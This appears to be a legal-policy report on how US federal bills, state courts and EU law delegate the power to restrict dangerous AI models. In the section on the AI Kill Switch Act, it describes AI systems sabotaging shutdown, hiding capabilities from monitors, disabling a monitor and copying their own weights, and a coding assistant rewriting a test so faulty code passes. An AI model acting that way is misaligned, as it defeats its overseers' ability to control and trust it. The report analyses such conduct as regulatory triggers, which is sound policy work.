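The procedure protects developers in several ways. The secretary must state in each order what would end it, and must lift the order once the danger has passed. The secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on essentially the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days.

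The duty to disclose all the information behind an order has no exception for classified evidence. A secretary who wanted to rely on secret National Security Agency (NSA) tests would have to show them to the developer or leave them out of the case. Due process requires less disclosure, since the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold classified evidence from Ralls.

The bill's main legal weakness is that no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on certain constitutional claims. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never decide whether there had been enough evidence for it, although the developer would have lost up to 45 days of sales.

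The drug law in *Touby* postponed direct review for longer, but the Supreme Court noted that a defendant could contest a drug's listing at trial. The FRONTIER Act appears to block that defence, because it allows review of a provisional order only through a civil suit brought after a final order. But anyone who wilfully violates a provisional order faces up to 10 years in prison.

The bill also stops courts from re-examining a final order in enforcement proceedings. This is easier to defend, because the developer could already have challenged the order in the federal district court in Washington. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld a similar rule for wartime price controls. A person charged with breaking a provisional order that lapsed would have had no earlier chance to challenge it.

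Judges would probably read the clause on provisional orders as leaving the defence at trial intact, to avoid striking down the section. The exception for constitutional claims may not be enough, since it covers claims that the section, or the secretary's "structure or authority", is unconstitutional. A developer might instead claim that one order violated its right to free speech. Congress could remove the problem by letting the district court hear challenges to provisional orders within days.

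An order would also bind anyone who knows of it and acts in concert with the developer, which could include a cloud company that hosts the model. Only the developer could apply for a hearing or ask the secretary to lift the order.

The court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. MetLife won under that standard because the regulators had not followed their own method. A secretary who ignored a published test would risk losing in court for the same reason.

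### Where the evidence would come from

If the secretary has published methods for judging the risk, the secretary must apply them in a written technical assessment before making the finding. But the bill doesn't require anyone to publish methods, so a secretary who published none could suspend a model without an assessment. A provisional order never requires an assessment.

The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but need not follow the advice. The bill therefore gives experts what this report calls a consultative role, and only if the under secretary is an expert or consults experts. It does not require the secretary to consult any scientist about a particular model. Expert panels would advise only on licences for verifiers.

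The Commerce Department would also have no right to test models itself. It could read the verifiers' reports and order additional assessments, but only the largest developers must hire verifiers. For a smaller frontier developer, the department would have incident reports, the developer's own documents, any audit reports, and whatever CAISI could learn with the developer's consent.

The bill would also set up a confidential channel for the public, including employees, to report incidents. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, so employees could lose their jobs for using the channel.

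A careful secretary would therefore have good reason to use CAISI voluntarily, because a judge would defer more to a finding based on repeatable tests by government specialists than to one based on news reports. The bill does less to prevent the opposite failure, where the secretary ignores a real danger. The secretary need not explain a refusal to act on a verifier's referral, and the twice-yearly report to Congress must list orders issued but need not list referrals declined.

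### The under secretary's powers

The appointments rules pose no problem for the emergency orders, because the Senate confirms the commerce secretary, who makes the final decision. The under secretary's position is legally less secure, because the secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, yet the official would write binding rules and grant or revoke verifiers' licences.

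The bill specifies who appoints the under secretary, which avoids the confusion in *Braidwood*, and the secretary could presumably dismiss the under secretary at will. But it doesn't say that the secretary can overturn the under secretary's rules or licensing decisions, whereas section 8 gives the secretary the final decision on emergency orders. A challenger could use that contrast to argue that the under secretary has no superior and so needs Senate confirmation. The government would reply that a department head generally supervises subordinates. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that lets the secretary review all of the under secretary's decisions.

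The under secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the bill covers, but may not lower them. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". That is accurate on this point, because raising a threshold only frees companies from duties and cannot extend the law to anyone Congress left out.

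The bill would not cover a model below 10^26 operations, however dangerous CAISI found it. The under secretary must choose thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but cannot do so if some of those developers fall below that limit.

An emergency order partly fills this gap because it also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. A developer could not avoid the order by distilling Model B into a smaller system, but the order would not apply to an unconnected competitor that distilled Model B.

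The threshold clause also mistakenly refers to lettered subsections of the definitions section, which has only numbered paragraphs. The letters match the order of the definitions, so a court would probably correct the mistake, but a developer could litigate it to cause delay.

### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause would make it harder to repeat the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

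Officials could still try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as Lutnick's stated worry about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. But the clause applies if catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason, so the developer could try to prove the real motive, as Anthropic did before Judge Lin. The loose definition of "imminent" would then help the developer, because the clause forbids more actions outside section 8 when more risks count as imminent.

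Under the bill, no other law authorises such an action unless it expressly refers to section 8. A later Congress could still override this rule without mentioning it, as the Supreme Court explained about a similar provision in 2012. A President might also claim power as commander in chief. Since the 1952 steel seizure case, courts have treated such a claim as weakest when Congress has forbidden the action.

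### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It would require companies that offer such a system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, to keep the technical ability to shut the system down and to cut off users.

The Homeland Security secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects computer networks. If the secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the secretary could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The incidents are:

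- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which includes the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

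Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this bill requires the secretary to find that something has happened, not predict that it will. That is closer to the trade laws, under which Madison declared that France had changed its edicts. But only one of the four kinds of incident has a minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes could therefore count, because it is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. The secretary's response must be proportionate, which would probably satisfy a court, but the secretary could still choose which of many companies with minor incidents to act against.

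The bill would also be of little use to an AI institute, because it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing." If CAISI's testers watched Model B disable its monitor and copy its own weights, the secretary could not act on the result. A model that gave novices substantial help with a pathogen would not meet the trigger either, unless deaths or another incident had already occurred.

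Even the breach that prompted the bill may fall outside it. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

The clause most open to a delegation challenge lets the secretary rewrite the law's coverage. The secretary must update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days and every year afterwards. In doing so, the secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies that could advance AI capabilities in national security, the systems' capabilities and release, and any other factors the secretary finds relevant. The bill sets no goal for the new definitions and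 no upper or lower limit. The secretary could lower the revenue threshold from $100 million to $1 million, or drop it and cover any hospital that offers a chatbot to its patients.

The government could point out that the law still concerns shutting down AI systems and exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. Because the existing test is lenient, a court would more likely interpret the clause narrowly, as Stevens did with the benzene law, than strike it down. A judge could also cite the major questions doctrine to reject a dramatic expansion. Congress could avoid the issue by adding a purpose like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which directs the under secretary to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

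The Senate confirms both the Homeland Security secretary and the CISA director, so their appointments are sound. Court review would come sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, since a company could petition the D.C. Circuit as soon as it received an order. The company would also have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and not answering would count as a refusal.

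But the order would have no expiry date, and the bill doesn't require the secretary to lift it when the danger ends or to give the company written reasons. The company would get no hearing before the order took effect and isn't guaranteed one afterwards. Courts would probably require an explanation anyway, but adding a deadline and a hearing would make the bill less vulnerable to a due process challenge.

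The bill's penalties raise the jury issue from *Jarkesy*. The secretary could assess up to $20 million a day after an in-house hearing, and the bill does not say whether a company could wait for a jury trial before paying, as carriers facing FCC penalties could.

### Compulsory testing in the Energy Department

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, delegates the least of the three. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the energy secretary would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over any requested material, including code, training data and weights. The tests would include classified evaluations, and testers would try at least as hard as real attackers to bypass safeguards.

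No one could release a covered model unless its developer took part in the testing programme, but the developer could release it whatever the results. This bill would not stop a developer from releasing a model the day after it gave testers a working design for a pathogen. The programme would therefore gather evidence without designating any model as hazardous. The energy secretary would send Congress a plan within 360 days, with options for standards, licensing and nationalisation, and Congress would decide whether to adopt any of it.

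This design offers little basis for a nondelegation challenge, because Congress would set the threshold and impose the ban, and would have to approve any new definition of the covered systems. It also satisfies the appointments rules, because the Senate confirms the energy secretary.

The access clause is more vulnerable. If "taking part" means finishing the tests, the department could delay a release by requesting more material or working slowly, and the developer would have no adverse finding to challenge. A time limit would fix that. Developers would also object to handing over model weights, their most valuable trade secret. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected part of a pesticide maker's similar complaint because the company had submitted its data knowing how the government could use it. The daily fine has a minimum of $1 million, so a court could not set a lower one even for a trivial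 breach.

Legisletter mentions no special appeal procedure. If the bill has none, a developer would sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but would first need a final action to challenge.

### If CAISI's own finding triggered the order

Congress could combine the Senate bill's compulsory testing with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and give CAISI the decisive finding. An amendment to section 8 might read:

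> If the Director of CAISI finds that a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary shall issue a provisional order within 48 hours, unless the Secretary rejects the finding and publishes the reasons.

Congress would be giving as much guidance as in the existing bill, because the definition of catastrophic risk would stay the same. It would have to create the position of director by statute and specify who appoints the director, because an ordinary NIST employee could not simply receive this power. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges were officers, and that their appointments were invalid because agency staff had made them.

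Under *Braidwood*, the director could be an inferior officer if the commerce secretary appointed the director, could dismiss them and could reject the finding. If the secretary could not reject the finding, the threat of dismissal would be the only remaining control, and it may not be enough. Placing the amendment inside section 8 would also matter, because the exclusivity clause could make an order under a separate law unenforceable.

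Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a model stays on the market if the secretary does nothing. Under the amendment, CAISI's finding would lead to a suspension unless the secretary publicly took responsibility for rejecting it. A secretary could still protect a favoured company, but the decision would be public.

The amendment would make CAISI's current work harder. Companies share unreleased models with it partly because it cannot punish them. If its findings could force a product off the market, fewer would do so voluntarily, and Congress would have to make access compulsory, as the Senate bill does. Developers would also need some protections earlier in the process, including a chance to respond to CAISI's test results before the director makes the finding, unless there is no time.

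The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closer to this approach but relies on the NSA. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

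These recommendations would be binding, much like the Task Force's grades for preventive care. The Senate confirms the NSA's director, who works under the defense secretary, so the bill should satisfy the appointments rules as long as the defense secretary can overrule a recommendation. The bill also keeps the agency from blocking a model by delay, since a developer may release the model if the government misses its deadline. The harder question is how much guidance Congress would give on what the NSA may recommend. An agency told to look for dangerous capabilities might recommend anything from a small fix to retraining the model.

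### The bills in December 2026

None of the three main bills has become law, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee on 23 July. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In August, Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee session on the bill in September and new rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach.

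On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The July bill would override state laws that put new duties on developers in the areas it covers, while the revised version would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported the change on 29 November, when the full text had not yet appeared.

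*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. None of these accounts mentions a change to the emergency orders, and the problems with court review and the word "imminent" will remain unless the full text fixes them.

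The Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, became chair-elect of the House Democratic caucus on 18 November and wants to pass the bill before this Congress ends. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and Legisletter lists no later action.

Democrats will control both houses in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. President Trump has objected to rules that might slow the industry and encouraged companies to police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In September he signed an accord with leading AI executives that relies mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. His June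 executive order had already moved in that direction. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that an early draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, but the signed order cut this to 30.

If Trump vetoed a designation law, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

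## Do US states set stricter limits?

Some states do. Each state constitution has its own rules on delegation, and several state courts have struck down statutes that would probably have passed the federal intelligible principle test. These rules would affect a hazard designation law passed in California or New York but not one passed by Congress.

The Supreme Court of Florida struck down at least three state laws for excessive delegation in the 1970s alone, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court has struck down only two federal laws under the nondelegation doctrine in its history. In 1974, the Florida court rejected a law on dredging in Sarasota County. It rejected a land-use law in *Askew v. Cross Key Waterways* (1978), and soon afterwards relied on *Askew* to reject a law that set up a commission for mobile home parks.

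Other states are as lenient as the federal courts. In 1972 Washington's highest court decided that exact legislative standards no longer served any purpose and that courts should instead ask whether the agency followed fair procedures.

The wording of the constitutions explains only part of this difference. Florida's constitution expressly forbids members of one branch from exercising another branch's powers, and the judges in *Askew* relied heavily on that clause. But they acknowledged that some of the lenient states have similar clauses. Pennsylvania's constitution, like the federal one, only vests legislative power in the legislature, yet Pennsylvania's court has enforced that clause more strictly than the federal courts enforce theirs.

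### Florida's areas of critical state concern

A 1972 Florida law let state planners recommend land for designation as an "area of critical state concern". The Governor and cabinet then had 45 days to accept, change or reject the recommendation. Designation let the state override local rules on almost all building, mining and clearing in the area. Land could qualify if it contained or significantly affected environmental, historical, natural or archaeological resources of regional or statewide importance, or if it was connected with a major public facility or investment. The Governor and cabinet could designate up to 5 percent of the state, about 1.8 million acres. They designated the 322,690-acre Green Swamp and nearly all of the Florida Keys.

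Justice Alan Sundberg, writing for the court, held that the legislature had left officials to decide which places most needed protection. The law did not rank one kind of resource above another, so the officials could have chosen historic St. Augustine, the Atlantic shore or the banks of the Suwannee River. A judge reviewing their choice could not tell whether it matched what legislators wanted. The state argued that public notice and hearings would prevent arbitrary decisions. Sundberg called that approach "entirely reasonable" but said Florida had never adopted it.

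The court did not object to vague phrases such as "significant impact", which an agency can refine through rules. It also discussed laws with loose standards in California, Rhode Island and New Jersey that had survived similar challenges. Rhode Island's law required only that officials consider the "best public interest" before letting anyone alter a wetland. In each state, the legislature had already defined the area that the agency would regulate.

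An AI law would fail for the same reason if it let a board restrict any "model of critical public concern" that significantly affected health, security, jobs or privacy. The invented Act would have a much better chance, because its legislature has chosen one danger, biological weapons, and the Board decides only whether a model helps substantially. Sundberg contrasted the land law with a law that lets officials determine "some fact upon which the law by its own terms operates", as contingent legislation does.

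Sundberg suggested two fixes. The legislature could name the protected areas itself, as it had already done for the Big Cypress swamp, or it could ratify recommendations that officials had prepared. Florida's legislature did something close to both. The Florida Senate's *2018 Florida Statutes* (2018) include separate sections for the Green Swamp and the Keys. They also still let officials designate areas, under more detailed criteria, but officials must send each new designation to the legislature, which may reject or change it.

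### Pennsylvania and the latest edition of a medical guide

Mary Ann Protz injured her knee while working for a Pennsylvania school district in 2007 and began receiving total disability benefits. State law let her employer demand an examination to measure how impaired she was. The doctor had to use the "most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association, a private body. Anyone rated below 50 percent moved to partial disability benefits, which end after 500 weeks. The doctor used the sixth edition and rated Protz at 10 percent. The fourth edition was current when the legislature passed the law in 1996.

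Pennsylvania requires its legislature to make the basic policy choices and to include standards that guide and restrain whoever carries them out. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeals Board*, the state's supreme court held that a workers' compensation law failed this test. The law required doctors to rate impairments using the latest edition of an American Medical Association guide, but it placed no limits on how the association could revise the guide. By changing the formula, the association could change how many injured workers kept full benefits. A lower court had tried to save the law by ordering doctors to use the fourth edition, but the supreme court struck down the whole section.

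Justice Max Baer, dissenting, did not think the law gave the association any legislative authority (Baer, 2017). Chief Justice Thomas Saylor agreed with the majority but left open the possibility of a different design. In *Protz, M., Aplt. v. WCAB (Derry Area SD)*, he objected to adopting future medical texts "at least in the absence of some sort of ongoing legislative or administrative review" (Saylor, 2017).

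In 2018 the legislature passed a replacement that names the sixth edition (second printing, April 2009) and lowers the cut-off from 50 to 35 percent. Pennsylvania's courts have upheld it. Doctors may use a later edition only if the legislature passes another law.

A state would create the same problem by requiring every frontier model to pass "the latest version" of an industry safety test. Whoever revised the test could decide which models stayed on the market by making it harder or easier. The law could name a dated version, but AI tests become outdated much faster than medical guides. Saylor's concurrence suggests instead having a state agency review each new version before it takes legal effect. German courts also restrict such dynamic references, which adopt whatever version is current.

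### Michigan's emergency powers

In *In re Certified Questions* (2020), Michigan's Supreme Court struck down the Emergency Powers of the Governor Act of 1945 by four votes to three. The Act let the Governor declare an emergency and issue whatever "reasonable" orders the Governor considered "necessary" to protect life and property. Governor Gretchen Whitmer used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to issue orders, including one that postponed non-essential medical procedures. Several medical providers and a patient awaiting knee surgery sued in federal court, and the federal judge asked the state's justices to interpret Michigan law.

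Justice Stephen Markman, writing for the majority, held that a legislature must give more precise guidance when it delegates more power, and that the amount of power depends on the delegation's duration as well as its breadth. Because the 1945 Act covered nearly everything a state can regulate, and an emergency lasted until the Governor declared it over, Markman thought the words "reasonable" and "necessary" did nothing to limit the Governor. The dissenters replied that courts had long accepted such words as adequate standards. The legislature repealed the Act in 2021 after a petition drive.

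The majority accepted that the pandemic was an emergency but objected to how much the Governor could then do, and for how long. A state AI law that let an official take "any necessary action" after a finding of danger might therefore fail in Michigan even if the finding was narrow and well supported. Michigan's other emergency law, from 1976, shows one way to limit such a power. An emergency under that law ends after 28 days unless both houses of the legislature agree to extend it.

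### Who can change the state AI laws

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois take different approaches to delegation, but all three rely mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and fines. None lets an expert body order a developer to withdraw a model, so they don't need a hazard trigger that would satisfy the stricter courts.

Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. This resembles the ratification that Sundberg suggested in Florida, and it avoids the delegation question because legislators make every change. California's constitution probably did not require limiting the department to recommendations. In a 1974 case that Sundberg quoted, a California court said that the legislature must resolve the "truly fundamental issues" and may leave the rest to others. The bill originally gave the Attorney General power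 to adjust the law's coverage. Legislators removed that power, but it would have had a good chance of surviving in court. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the June draft of the federal Great American AI Act copied the advisory approach and had the head of CAISI make the recommendations.

SB 53 does delegate one decision to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, and it must withdraw that permission if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions. A law that automatically accepted future federal requirements would raise the *Protz* problem, but SB 53 keeps a state agency responsible for checking them.

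New York delegated more through the RAISE Act, which, as amended, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write rules. The office can settle details without a new bill, but its rules can't contradict the definitions in the statute. New York's courts also limit how far an agency can stretch a general power. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's smoking rules because the council had made policy choices that legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on.

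The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to hazard designation. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendments dropped this ban, so the law does not require anyone to decide which risks are unreasonable.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire private, independent auditors but does not set up a system to license them, the Forum reports. The legislature passed the bill in 2026, and in June it was awaiting the governor's signature. Auditors who only report their findings raise no private delegation problem, but a *Protz* problem could arise if the law made them apply the latest edition of a private standard. Virginia considered licensing private verifiers, much as the FRONTIER Act would, but its legislature chose to study the idea instead.

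### What federal preemption would leave

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. The Trump administration has tried to do so without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement describing laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no such power. An agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, so this is also a dispute about delegation. Colorado had replaced its law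 with a milder one in May, before any court ruled on the suits against the original.

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

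The word "new" could cover only laws passed after the federal one, which would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in effect. But the word "enforce" suggests that existing laws would also lose their effect, and a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

On that reading, the clause would override most of each of the three state laws. California could no longer enforce its rules on safety plans or incident reports, so the Department of Technology would have little reason to recommend new definitions. Illinois would lose its audit requirement. California's and Illinois's protections for employees who report dangers would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas the clause covers. New York might also keep its requirement that large developers file information about their ownership, since that information is not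 about catastrophic risk.

The clause is less clear about a state hazard designation law. It would bar a state from requiring approval before release, or from making a developer hand over a model for outside testing. It is less clear whether it would stop a state board from testing a publicly available chatbot and ordering the developer to stop offering it in that state. The order would not require the developer to disclose anything, undergo an audit or report an incident, but the developer would argue that it depended on an outside evaluation, which the second area covers. The developer could not rely on the bill's exclusivity clause, because that binds only federal officials.

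Supporters of federal AI safety law disagreed about preemption even before the July bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written". For three years, that draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The July bill's preemption covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

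Trahan's revised version, which would override only weaker state laws, would be better for California, New York and Illinois, but somebody would have to decide which laws are weaker. Deadlines are easy to compare. New York and Illinois require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while the June federal draft generally allowed 15 days. Penalties are harder to compare. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation, and the July bill allows up to $1 million for each day a violation lasts. New York's maximum fine is larger for a one-day repeat violation, but the federal fine could reach $30 million for a violation that lasts a month.

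If the full text leaves that comparison to judges, developers may have to litigate each state law separately. Congress could instead let the commerce secretary decide, but the secretary's finding would determine whether a state law remained in force. Congress would have to tell the secretary how to compare the laws, including whether to compare them provision by provision or as a whole.

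## How does the European Union divide the decision between experts and the Commission?

In the European Union, independent scientists can alert the authorities to a dangerous AI model, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate or restrict it. This division follows a line of cases that began in 1958. US courts mainly ask whether Congress supplied an intelligible principle, while EU judges look more closely at how much discretion has passed to a body that the EU's founding treaties did not create.

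### *Meroni* and the scrap levy

In the 1950s the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner, used a scheme to stabilise the price of scrap iron. Steelmakers paid a levy on the scrap they used, which subsidised more expensive imports. Two bodies set up under Belgian private law ran the scheme and calculated what each company owed. When the Italian steelmaker Meroni did not pay, the High Authority ordered it to pay and admitted that it had simply adopted the two bodies' figures.

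The Court of Justice annulled the order in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court, but it had delegated power to the Brussels bodies without those conditions. The Court also objected to how much the bodies could decide. It accepted the delegation of "clearly defined executive powers", whose use a judge can check against objective criteria. But it held that a wide margin of discretion replaces the delegator's choices with the delegate's and brings about "an actual transfer of responsibility" (both quoted in Patrin, 2021).

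In *Romano* (1981) the Court added that a committee of national officials could not adopt "acts having the force of law". According to *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014), many lawyers concluded that EU agencies could hold no discretionary powers. On that view, an expert agency could count a model's training operations but could not decide whether the model was unacceptably dangerous.

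### An agency that can ban trades

A short seller sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. After the financial crisis, the EU legislature (the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit) let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an expert agency, restrict short selling in an emergency. Stanley explains in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets* that ESMA may act only against a threat to the markets or to financial stability that national authorities have not addressed or cannot address.

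The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the Court to annul the power. It argued that deciding what threatens financial stability, and whether a ban would do more good than harm, requires the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbids. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, also recommended annulment, but for a different reason. The legislature had relied on its authority to harmonise national laws, and he thought emergency intervention by an agency went beyond harmonisation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013).

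The Court upheld the power in January 2014. As WLR Daily's *United Kingdom v European Parliament and another* (2014) summarises the ruling, ESMA's powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review", so the agency did not have the "very large measure of discretion" that the treaty forbids. The Court pointed to several limits:

- ESMA must consider whether a measure would significantly address the threat, and whether it would harm the efficiency of the markets or push trading to places with looser rules.
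- It may take only two kinds of measure, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. It can make investors disclose their short positions, or it can prohibit or set conditions on short selling.
- It must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system.
- A measure lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it.

The judges also distinguished *Meroni* because the Brussels bodies were private, whereas the EU legislature had created ESMA. They did not treat *Romano* as a bar because the treaties now let people challenge the acts of EU agencies in court, which presupposes that agencies may adopt binding acts.

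*The European Court of Justice selling us short* calls the judgment disappointing because it is brief and does not fully engage with Jääskinen's arguments. The Court never explained why "threat to financial stability" is a precise condition. Its tolerance resembles that of the US Supreme Court in *Touby*, but unlike the American judges, the European Court counted expertise in the agency's favour, stressing that fast-moving markets need authorities with a high degree of professional knowledge.

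### Who decided the fate of Banco Popular

On 7 June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, adopted a plan for the Spanish lender Banco Popular under which shareholders lost their entire investment and Banco Santander bought the bank for one euro. Under the banking rules, the Board's plan takes effect only if the Commission endorses it, and the Commission or the Council can object within 24 hours. The Commission endorsed this plan the same day, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 90/22* (2022).

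Investors sued the Board, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, heard their claims and rejected them. The Commission appealed even though its side had won, because it thought the investors had sued the wrong body. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in *Commission v Single Resolution Board* (2024). Choosing whether and how to rescue a bank involves wide discretion, and under *Meroni* the Commission must take responsibility for that choice. The Board's plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it, so investors could challenge only the Commission's decision.

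Under the judgment, it matters who signs a decision because that determines whom an injured company can sue. The judgment is less strict about how carefully the signatory must review the decision. In *Meroni* the High Authority lost partly because it had copied the bodies' figures, yet in the Banco Popular case the Commission had less than a day to examine a complex rescue, though an important difference is that the Commission could have refused it.

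### What the legislature must settle itself

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union governs a separate kind of delegation, from the legislature to the Commission. A law may let the Commission amend or supplement its "non-essential elements" through delegated acts. The essential elements must stay in the law, which must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation.

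In 2012 the Court applied the same distinction, under an older procedure, to rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders. The Council had adopted rules on intercepting ships and rescuing migrants without Parliament's full involvement. The Court annulled them because they required political choices between conflicting interests and could seriously affect people's fundamental rights. This limit, already law in the EU, is close to the one Justice Gorsuch proposes for Congress.

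The AI Act uses delegated acts under Article 290 to update its numerical thresholds. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 training operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also use delegated acts to update the criteria for designating individual models. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The US Supreme Court ruled out a veto by a single house of Congress in 1983, so American bills that provide for legislative approval must require a new law or a joint resolution.

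Article 290 would probably allow the Commission to raise the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so raising the number as those models improve would follow the legislature's choice. Lowering it to catch every commercial chatbot would change what the law is about, and a developer could argue that the Commission had rewritten an essential element.

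### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into ordinary ones and those with "systemic risk". Article 52 sets out most of the procedure:

1. A developer trains a model with more than 10^25 operations. The Act then presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, which put it in the systemic-risk class.
2. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.
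3. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the classification stands.
4. The Commission may also designate a model that the presumption does not cover, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It must judge whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models in the class.
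5. After six months, the developer of a designated model may ask for a reassessment, but only for new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again.

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider in step 4, including the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the results of capability tests, the model's access to tools, and how many businesses and individuals use it. The annex doesn't weight these factors or set a passing score.

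Most of this procedure works without anyone finding a danger. A developer crosses the threshold by using a lot of computing power, and then has to disprove the risk instead of waiting for an official to prove it. This reverses the burden of proof that Justice Stevens put on the US workplace safety agency in the benzene case, though the consequence is milder. Classification leaves the model on the market but obliges the developer to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

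### The panel's alert and the Commission's powers

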